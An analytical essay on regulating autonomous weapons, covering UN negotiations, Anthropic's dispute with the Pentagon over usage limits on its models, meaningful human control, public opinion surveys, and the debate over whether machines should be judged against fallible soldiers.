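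Most governments support some action on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on them by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and 164 to 6 a year later, and Owuamanam counts more than 120 states in favour of a treaty. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined the mine treaty, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the main developers.

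Owuamanam points to a more hopeful precedent. In 1995, members of this same convention banned blinding laser weapons before they had spread among armies. Such a laser is a distinct object with a narrow use, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. The convention has no inspectors, and examining the drone itself would not be enough without its code, settings and logs. The draft's traceability requirement could make such checks possible after an attack, if the army that carried it out agreed to hand over the records.

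### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

A supplier can also try to set the rule. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then disputed how the military could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

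The limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance rest on different kinds of reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. This objection is about performance, so test results could overturn it. He opposed domestic mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. Better models would not answer that objection, and a program that tracked everyone without error might be worse than one that often failed.

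Amodei also said that autonomous weapons would need proper oversight and safeguards, which did not yet exist. Whether that requirement is met also depends partly on evidence, but accuracy alone would not meet it. He did not say what error rate would be low enough or who should measure it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. He objected to letting a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. A commander who relies on a model has good reason to worry that it might refuse a task during a battle, or that the supplier might interpret "fully autonomous" more broadly than she does. Unlike a company, an elected government is also accountable to voters.

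Still, a supplier that thinks its product is unfit for a job can reasonably refuse to sell it for that job, and the government can buy from someone else. The government went much further. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The designations restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

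Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of them unlawful, calling it "arbitrary and capricious" and finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech (Isenberg 2026, *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk. The conservative commentator Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, saw the ruling as vindicating Hegseth's view that the military need not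 depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. After the second ruling, Anthropic had won against one designation and remained subject to the other, although the appeals court delayed the effect of its decision. The company said it was considering further review. Neither case settled whether a machine may choose whom to attack.

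The two sides' stated positions on weapons were similar. A model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon ought to fail the tests in Directive 3000.09, and Parnell had denied any wish to remove people entirely. They disagreed about who should judge. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and holds the classified test results. An outside body with access to both sides' information could have tested the reliability claim, but not the claim that no company should restrict a lawful military operation.

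Anthropic's limit would also have been hard to enforce. The company can train a model to refuse some requests, but it may not be able to see what users do with the answers on a classified network. The limit also covered only fully autonomous weapons, so Claude could still help people find targets, as it reportedly did with Maven during the war with Iran.

### What is the human for?

"Meaningful human control" became the usual name for what such rules should protect after the British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. A person who presses a button without understanding why does not have meaningful control, but the term doesn't specify how much the person must understand or what that understanding is meant to achieve.

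The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks this vagueness is the main problem with most policy proposals on military AI, including those that call for "appropriate human judgment". She wants rule-makers to be "explicit about why we want humans involved", according to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works. Her taxonomy separates the purpose, type and target of human involvement, where the target is what the policy is supposed to govern. For instance, the rule "A human must approve each strike" specifies a type of involvement but no purpose, and leaves unclear whether it also governs the software that drew up the list of targets.

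Amoroso and Tamburrini had already proposed three purposes in the article that also set out the five levels of control. The person should act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. Each purpose calls for something different in practice:

| Purpose | What the person would need | Could a better machine make her unnecessary? |
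|---|---|---|
| Catch the machine's errors | Time, and information the machine lacks | Yes, if she no longer improves the results |
| Answer for the attack | Enough knowledge and freedom to refuse | Not by accuracy alone, though the law could assign responsibility to someone else |
| Decide as a moral agent | Awareness of whom the attack may kill, and the final choice | No |

An officer can fulfil one purpose of human oversight and fail another. A commander who releases a drone over a battlefield and formally accepts responsibility for the attack cannot catch a mistake the drone makes an hour later. A reviewer with fresh satellite images may catch many mistakes but have no authority over the strike.

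Amoroso and Tamburrini would require strict human control by default, because nobody can yet predict well enough how autonomous weapons will behave. States could agree internationally on exceptions for listed weapons if less control would still guard against errors, keep humans responsible, and preserve human moral agency. Evidence could therefore help justify giving a machine more freedom, but only if it addressed all three purposes and states agreed.

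The four rules look quite different when compared on what they leave to people:

| Rule | What people keep | Could good test results relax it? | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The decision to use the weapon, plus whatever judgment officials consider appropriate | Yes, they help a weapon win approval | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress |
| Red Cross proposals | The selection of human targets | Not for weapons that target people, but they could show that other weapons are predictable | Mainly each state |
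| UN draft of July 2026 | "Judgement and control" through listed measures | In part, by showing that a weapon's effects are predictable | Mainly each state |
| Anthropic's limit | Some part in selecting or attacking targets | Yes, on the company's stated reasoning, with proper oversight | Anthropic, as far as it can see how customers use the model |

Davidovic's criticism applies most strongly to the directive and least to the ban on targeting people. The Red Cross can describe a forbidden weapon by what triggers it, without describing a competent human supervisor. This makes the ban clearer, but it also lets an army comply by adding a person who approves everything.

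A vague word like "appropriate" can cover both a gun that must stop a mortar shell in seconds and an air strike that staff plan for weeks, when no single amount of time would suit both. Vagueness also lets diplomats agree on a phrase that each government interprets differently. But officials cannot check compliance with a phrase until somebody turns it into requirements. For the directive, they could set a minimum share of planted errors that the reviewers of a planned air strike must catch, and a different standard for the gun.

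In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Conradie also ask for procedures that outsiders can verify. Like Hawley, they argue that formal human control can turn into dependence on the machine. They propose that the EU or NATO adopt a standard with disclosure rules and mandatory reports of AI incidents, then offer it to other countries as a basis for negotiation. Allies could do this without Russia's consent. They add that such safeguards are in an army's own interest, since a missile that hits the wrong building has missed its target. That is a good argument for checks that improve accuracy, but a weaker one for a ban that would hold even if it made strikes less accurate.

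### What the public accepts

Public opinion could push governments towards one kind of rule or another. In January 2026, before the war with Iran, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. A thousand people took part in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. They rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a seven-point scale:

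| | Not directly lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine's role grew. The system that destroys enemy units by itself had the least support in every country. This gives some backing to people who want to keep a human in lethal decisions, although the six descriptions differ in more than lethality and autonomy. For example, helping soldiers evacuate safely sounds more appealing than suggesting attacks, whoever makes the decision.

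People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive of its military uses in general, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. The belief that machines must never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for support of the fully autonomous weapon. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI also supported military AI more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would make the answers about benefits, risks and support rise together.

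The public therefore objects most strongly to the kind of weapon that the Red Cross and Anthropic wanted to restrict. People were more accepting of software that identifies targets for air strikes, which is closer to what Lavender and Maven did. A politician who followed these preferences might ban autonomous weapons and leave target lists almost unregulated. After the school strike in Minab, people might answer the question about target lists differently.

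The survey can't show how many people would change their minds about autonomous weapons if the machines made fewer mistakes. Its description of the autonomous system gave no error rate and did not say whether the "enemy units" were soldiers, tanks or missiles. Jungherr and colleagues measured only opposition on principle, and cite other research in which some people's objections depended on the expected results. Pollsters could separate the two groups by telling half the respondents that the system wrongly attacks half as many civilians as soldiers do. They could also vary the target between a missile and a person, to see whether the public would draw the line where the Red Cross does.

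## Kevin Jon Heller and his critics on comparing humans with machines

Opponents of autonomous weapons differ on whether better results would change their minds. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Christian Enemark sorts their arguments into two kinds. Agency-focused arguments concern who makes the decision to kill, and usually hold that only a human can make a moral one. Outcome-focused arguments concern what happens to the people caught up in the war, and are the only kind that test results bear on directly.

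Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argued for autonomous weapons on the basis of their outcomes in a 2023 article in the Harvard National Security Journal. In 2025 the journal published two replies and his response.

### Heller's argument

The argument of Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, runs roughly as follows, with the fourth premise spelled out in his later response:

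1. Critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his emotions in check.
2. Real soldiers are not like that. Bias, fatigue, noise, fear and anger distort their judgment, above all in combat.
3. The right test is therefore relative. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given setting if it complies with international humanitarian law there at least as well as soldiers do.
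4. The state that wants the weapon must show that it passes.
5. Machines will probably improve faster than soldiers, so some of them will pass eventually.

Heller thinks the law may even require the use of a weapon that passes, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. In his response, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he expects machines to pass first in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

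He has good evidence for the second premise. In one experiment, trained officers judged how threatening approaching aircraft were in six 18-minute simulations. The officers paid too little attention to how common real threats were, and they remembered facts that fitted their conclusions better than facts that didn't. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

Heller also doubts that a human supervisor would help much, since people trust machines too much or too little. He prefers "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Under this approach, people choose a lawful class of target in advance and check that the weapon can handle it, while they are calm and have time to think. Aegis crews do something similar when they write doctrine statements.

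### Does the machine decide anything?

Heller argues that a machine never decides to kill, in reply to critics who say that it must not. The machine carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so the people who programmed and launched it made the decision. Armed forces have long used weapons like this without much protest. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, attacks any submarine it finds within range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War fired a torpedo at any passing submarine that sounded Soviet. Soldiers also shoot at places where the enemy might be hiding, to see whether anyone shoots back.

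Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of war, reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that giving a machine a role that used to depend on human judgment changes the act, even if the machine decides as a person would and the results improve. A soldier who fires into a wood may not know who is there, but he understands what it means to kill somebody. They also consider the torpedo a poor comparison for AI systems that select from a much broader range of targets.

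How much the human settles before releasing a weapon probably matters more than whether the word "decide" applies to the weapon. An officer who lays a mine triggered by the sound of a Soviet submarine has made nearly every important judgment, because almost anything that sounds like a Soviet submarine is one. But an officer who sends a drone to find fighters in a town leaves the drone to make the hardest judgment, which is telling a fighter from a shopkeeper who keeps a rifle. If the drone relies on a trained neural network, nobody wrote down the rules it uses to make that distinction. Heller's answer therefore works well for mines and torpedoes, but less well for weapons that pick out people.

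### A law for flawed humans

Schwarz and Renic argue that international humanitarian law assumes human agents with human faults, so scoring people and machines on the same technical scale misses the law's purpose. Heller replies that the law already has a "machine logic". It relies on binary distinctions, such as combatant or civilian and fighting or surrendering, which mostly depend on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. One who secretly wants to surrender is not protected until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller accepts that visible signs are not enough in some cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

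This describes a war between uniformed armies fairly well, but it is less true of the hills of Kunar, where the people on the ridge were girls with sickles. Proportionality doesn't reduce to a pair either, because, as Enemark points out, a human life and a military objective have no common unit. Arkin's ethical governor could compare them only because his team had made up a table of values.

### Who answers for a mistake

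Heller admits that autonomous weapons will sometimes do things that nobody intended or foresaw, leaving nobody to convict. But soldiers' mistakes can also leave nobody to convict. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has committed no war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. Heller argues that this gap in criminal responsibility counts against machines only if they make it larger. Having many people involved can even narrow it. Suppose a weapon mistakes police officers for soldiers. The person who launched it may not have known of the flaw, but a programmer who did could be convicted of aiding the crime.

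Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to using the existing accountability gap as a baseline, because she considers that gap a failing in itself. She argues that armies too often describe systemic failures as "mistakes". AI adds more people to the chain, such as those who label the training data, and each can believe someone else was at fault. Responsibility may become so diffuse that it is "effectively erased". Courts might also make the nearest operator a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, as happened to pilots when automation took over more of the flying. Enemark adds that holding somebody to account is not enough if that person could neither understand nor stop what the machine was doing.

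Bo's objection would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes, because the remaining victims' families would still have nobody to hold responsible. But in that case, a ban based on this objection could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers kill 20 civilians by mistake and a court convicts one of the soldiers, while machines would have killed ten with no conviction. The ban would then result in one conviction and ten more deaths.

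Changing the law seems better. Bo expects criminal law to shift its focus to people who fail to supervise a weapon or who knowingly take risks with it. Heller's own case for certification supports such a change. The law can reasonably forgive a frightened soldier who had one second to choose, but a programmer who had a year to find the fault has a much weaker excuse.

### The freedom to hold fire

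A common argument from dignity is that a machine treats its victim as an object. Heller replies that the crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet does too, and that most victims of a long-range attack could never tell whether a person or a machine had fired. Some victims might even prefer an accurate machine to a soldier with a bayonet.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make an argument in *Programmed to Obey* that withstands these replies. They grant that machines may follow the law better than people do. But the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants without obliging them to. A soldier can decline to fire, as Orwell did, out of mercy or for reasons they cannot explain. A machine that attacks everything matching its instructions uses the law's permission fully. If soldiers spare one lawful target in 50, then in 5,000 lawful engagements they spare 100 people whom such a machine would have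 attacked, though both would score perfectly on compliance.

Heller is sceptical about mercy because a soldier who escapes may kill later, and an army that often held its fire might lose to an aggressor. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller also thinks that soldiers' anger and fear do more harm than their compassion does good.

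A designer could imitate mercy by having the weapon spare one lawful target in 50 at random. That would save as many lives, but it wouldn't satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, who value the open choice itself. Their argument is therefore agency-focused, even though the choice may save lives. It is weakest when the attacker cannot see anyone to spare, as when an artillery crew shells a radar 50 miles away. They object less to decision aids, because a person can still decide not to attack. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender could still make that decision, but hardly knew enough to do so.

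### Which humans?

Heller's test requires an error rate for soldiers, and Bo points out that nobody has good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target. Heller answers with laboratory studies, figures on how accurately soldiers shoot, and an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Like Lewis's figures, that estimate doesn't provide an error rate to compare with a machine's. Shooting accurately is also a different skill from choosing the right target.

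The result also depends on which soldiers the testers choose. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements an exhausted platoon makes ten wrongful attacks, a rested crew with current maps makes four, and a machine makes six. The machine passes if the testers compare it with the platoon, but not if they compare it with the crew. Enemark also sees a danger that, with human frailty as the benchmark, a worse machine becomes acceptable if soldiers' conduct gets worse. Adding a fixed limit on wrongful attacks to the comparison would prevent that.

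Heller expects soldiers to improve little, because training seldom removes biases and armies do not choose the situations that soldiers face in combat. His claim about combat situations is too strong, since planners in Afghanistan did change them after 2009. A new weapon should therefore be compared with what the same money could do for people, such as providing more analysts or a clearer display.

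Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, thinks comparing a machine with a soldier is a mistake, because people always maintain, launch and direct the machine. An anti-radiation missile, for example, generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its path, so if someone fires it near a civilian transmitter, it may hit the transmitter while working as designed. Wood would instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. That would also avoid separating human errors from machine errors, which Bo considers increasingly difficult.

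For teams of humans and machines, Heller proposes keeping people in the loop if the machine can't be trusted and leaving them out if it can. The experiment with rectangles suggests that this rule is too simple, because students with their own evidence improved on an equally accurate machine.

### Dust, test ranges and the rule of three

A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a desert, so Wood rejects any single score for reliability. The same problem affects a comparison of error rates. These invented figures are wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements:

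| | Clear air | Blowing dust |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | 15 |
| Machine | 4 | 40 |

If testers run nine-tenths of their trials in clear air, the machine averages 7.6 wrongful attacks and the soldiers 10.5, so the machine passes. In a campaign with dust half the time, the machine would average 22 and the soldiers 12.5. Using the machine in clear air and soldiers in dust would average 9.5, fewer than using either alone. This supports Heller's decision to compare machines and soldiers setting by setting, provided that the machine stops when the dust rises.

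Schwarz and Renic traced two of Heller's accuracy figures to their sources. One, 94.78 per cent, was a company's figure for software that classifies photographs of consumer goods. The other, nearly 95 per cent, came from a promotional video for a device that detects hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls. They are right that neither figure shows how a weapon would perform in war, though their wider claim that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks has dated badly.

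Bo argues that accuracy on a sample may not carry over to new circumstances. Heller argues that this problem is worse for soldiers, because no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death, whereas a machine feels no fear and can practise on far more situations. He is persuasive about fear but less so about the enemy, who can exploit the same weakness in every copy of a machine.

A weapon that never fails in testing may still fail more often than soldiers do. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the weapon fails less than about once in 100 attacks. If soldiers fail once in 200 attacks, testers would need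 about 600 trials without a failure to conclude that the machine is better.

Comparing two parties that both make mistakes takes more trials. If a machine makes five wrongful attacks per 1,000 and soldiers make ten, testers would need about 3,700 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the machine makes fewer.

The worst errors may be too rare to measure. Suppose a weapon attacks a civilian car once in 1,000 attacks, killing three people, and mistakes a full school for a barracks once in 10,000, killing 100. Over 10,000 attacks, the car errors would kill about 30 people and the school error about 100. In a test of 300 attacks, testers would have about a 72 per cent chance of seeing neither error. To rule out a school error that frequent, they would need about 30,000 trials that included realistic schools and produced no errors.

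Nobody can measure such a rare error in soldiers either, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Heller puts it on the state that wants the weapon, which leaves the job with soldiers whenever the evidence is unclear. This is cautious, but if the machine is better, waiting for proof means more civilian deaths.

He doesn't say how sure the state must be. It would make sense to demand more proof before an army fields thousands of copies, which could all share one fault, than before it fields a few weapons in a place where investigators can examine every attack afterwards.

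### If the human kills more civilians

If fair trials showed that soldiers wrongly kill 30 civilians per 1,000 attacks and a machine only ten, reserving attacks for humans would mean 20 more of these deaths per 1,000 attacks. Some philosophers accept such a difference. Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, could oppose even a robot that followed the law perfectly. Others would not accept it, including Robert Sparrow, who thinks that a killer must acknowledge the target as a person but concedes that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for the machines. Duncan Purves and two colleagues write that a fall from 10,000 civilian deaths to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection.

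Heller considers the uncompromising view impossible to refute because it rests on a premise that people either accept or reject. But the people harmed by it would mostly be civilians in the country under attack, who have no say in whether it is adopted and might prefer the machine.

People can also oppose autonomous weapons because of their consequences, even if the machines outperform humans in every trial. The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that these weapons would make wars easier to start. A democratic government would lose fewer soldiers and, if the weapons were accurate, face less anger at home over harm to foreign civilians. If machines cut the deaths in a war from 1,000 to 600 but governments then fought two such wars instead of one, 1,200 people would die. Enemark mentions a related fear, that machines might escalate a conflict faster than people could follow.

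Heller replies that the objection applies equally to most weapons of the past century, and that a ban would also lead to the deaths of soldiers defending their country against an invader. Both points are reasons to doubt that a ban would be fair, but neither reduces the danger, which no trial of single attacks could measure.

### Fixed limits, with evidence inside them

On a mixed position, we use principles to set limits and evidence to decide how to divide the work between humans and machines within them. Lambert and Scholz's critical requirements came close to this. Enemark keeps meaningful human control as a fixed principle but lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation. In some settings the machine could engage only with a person's approval, and in others looser control would be enough.

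A government might, for example, forbid machines to select people as targets, hold a named commander responsible for every weapon released, and cap the rate of wrongful attacks. Within those limits, a ship's computer could fire at missiles over the open sea if trials showed it did better than the crew. A strike on a building would need an officer with her own source of information if trials showed she caught errors the machine missed.

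The outcome-focused objection is that a limit no evidence can change will eventually keep the worse performer in the job. If machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, a ban on the targeting of people by machines could kill some of those it was meant to protect. Heller prides himself on holding a position that evidence could prove wrong, and he could reasonably ask what evidence would justify lifting each limit.

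People who care most about agency have the opposite worry, that the limits will not hold. Schwarz and Renic think that comparing performance favours whatever can be counted, so the share of the work left to human judgment would tend to shrink. The human role might also become a formality. They cite a report that an operator of Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Enemark warns about weapons that can switch from human to machine control, because a commander under pressure could easily hand control to the machine.

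A government could answer part of each objection by stating the reason for every limit it places on machines. If a limit is based on a prediction, such as that machines will fail to recognise surrender, the government should publish the test result that would justify lifting it. If the limit is based on principle, the government should publish an estimate of how many people may die because of it, and legislators should vote on whether to accept those deaths. Removing either kind of limit should require another vote, so that a commander could not do it alone during a war.
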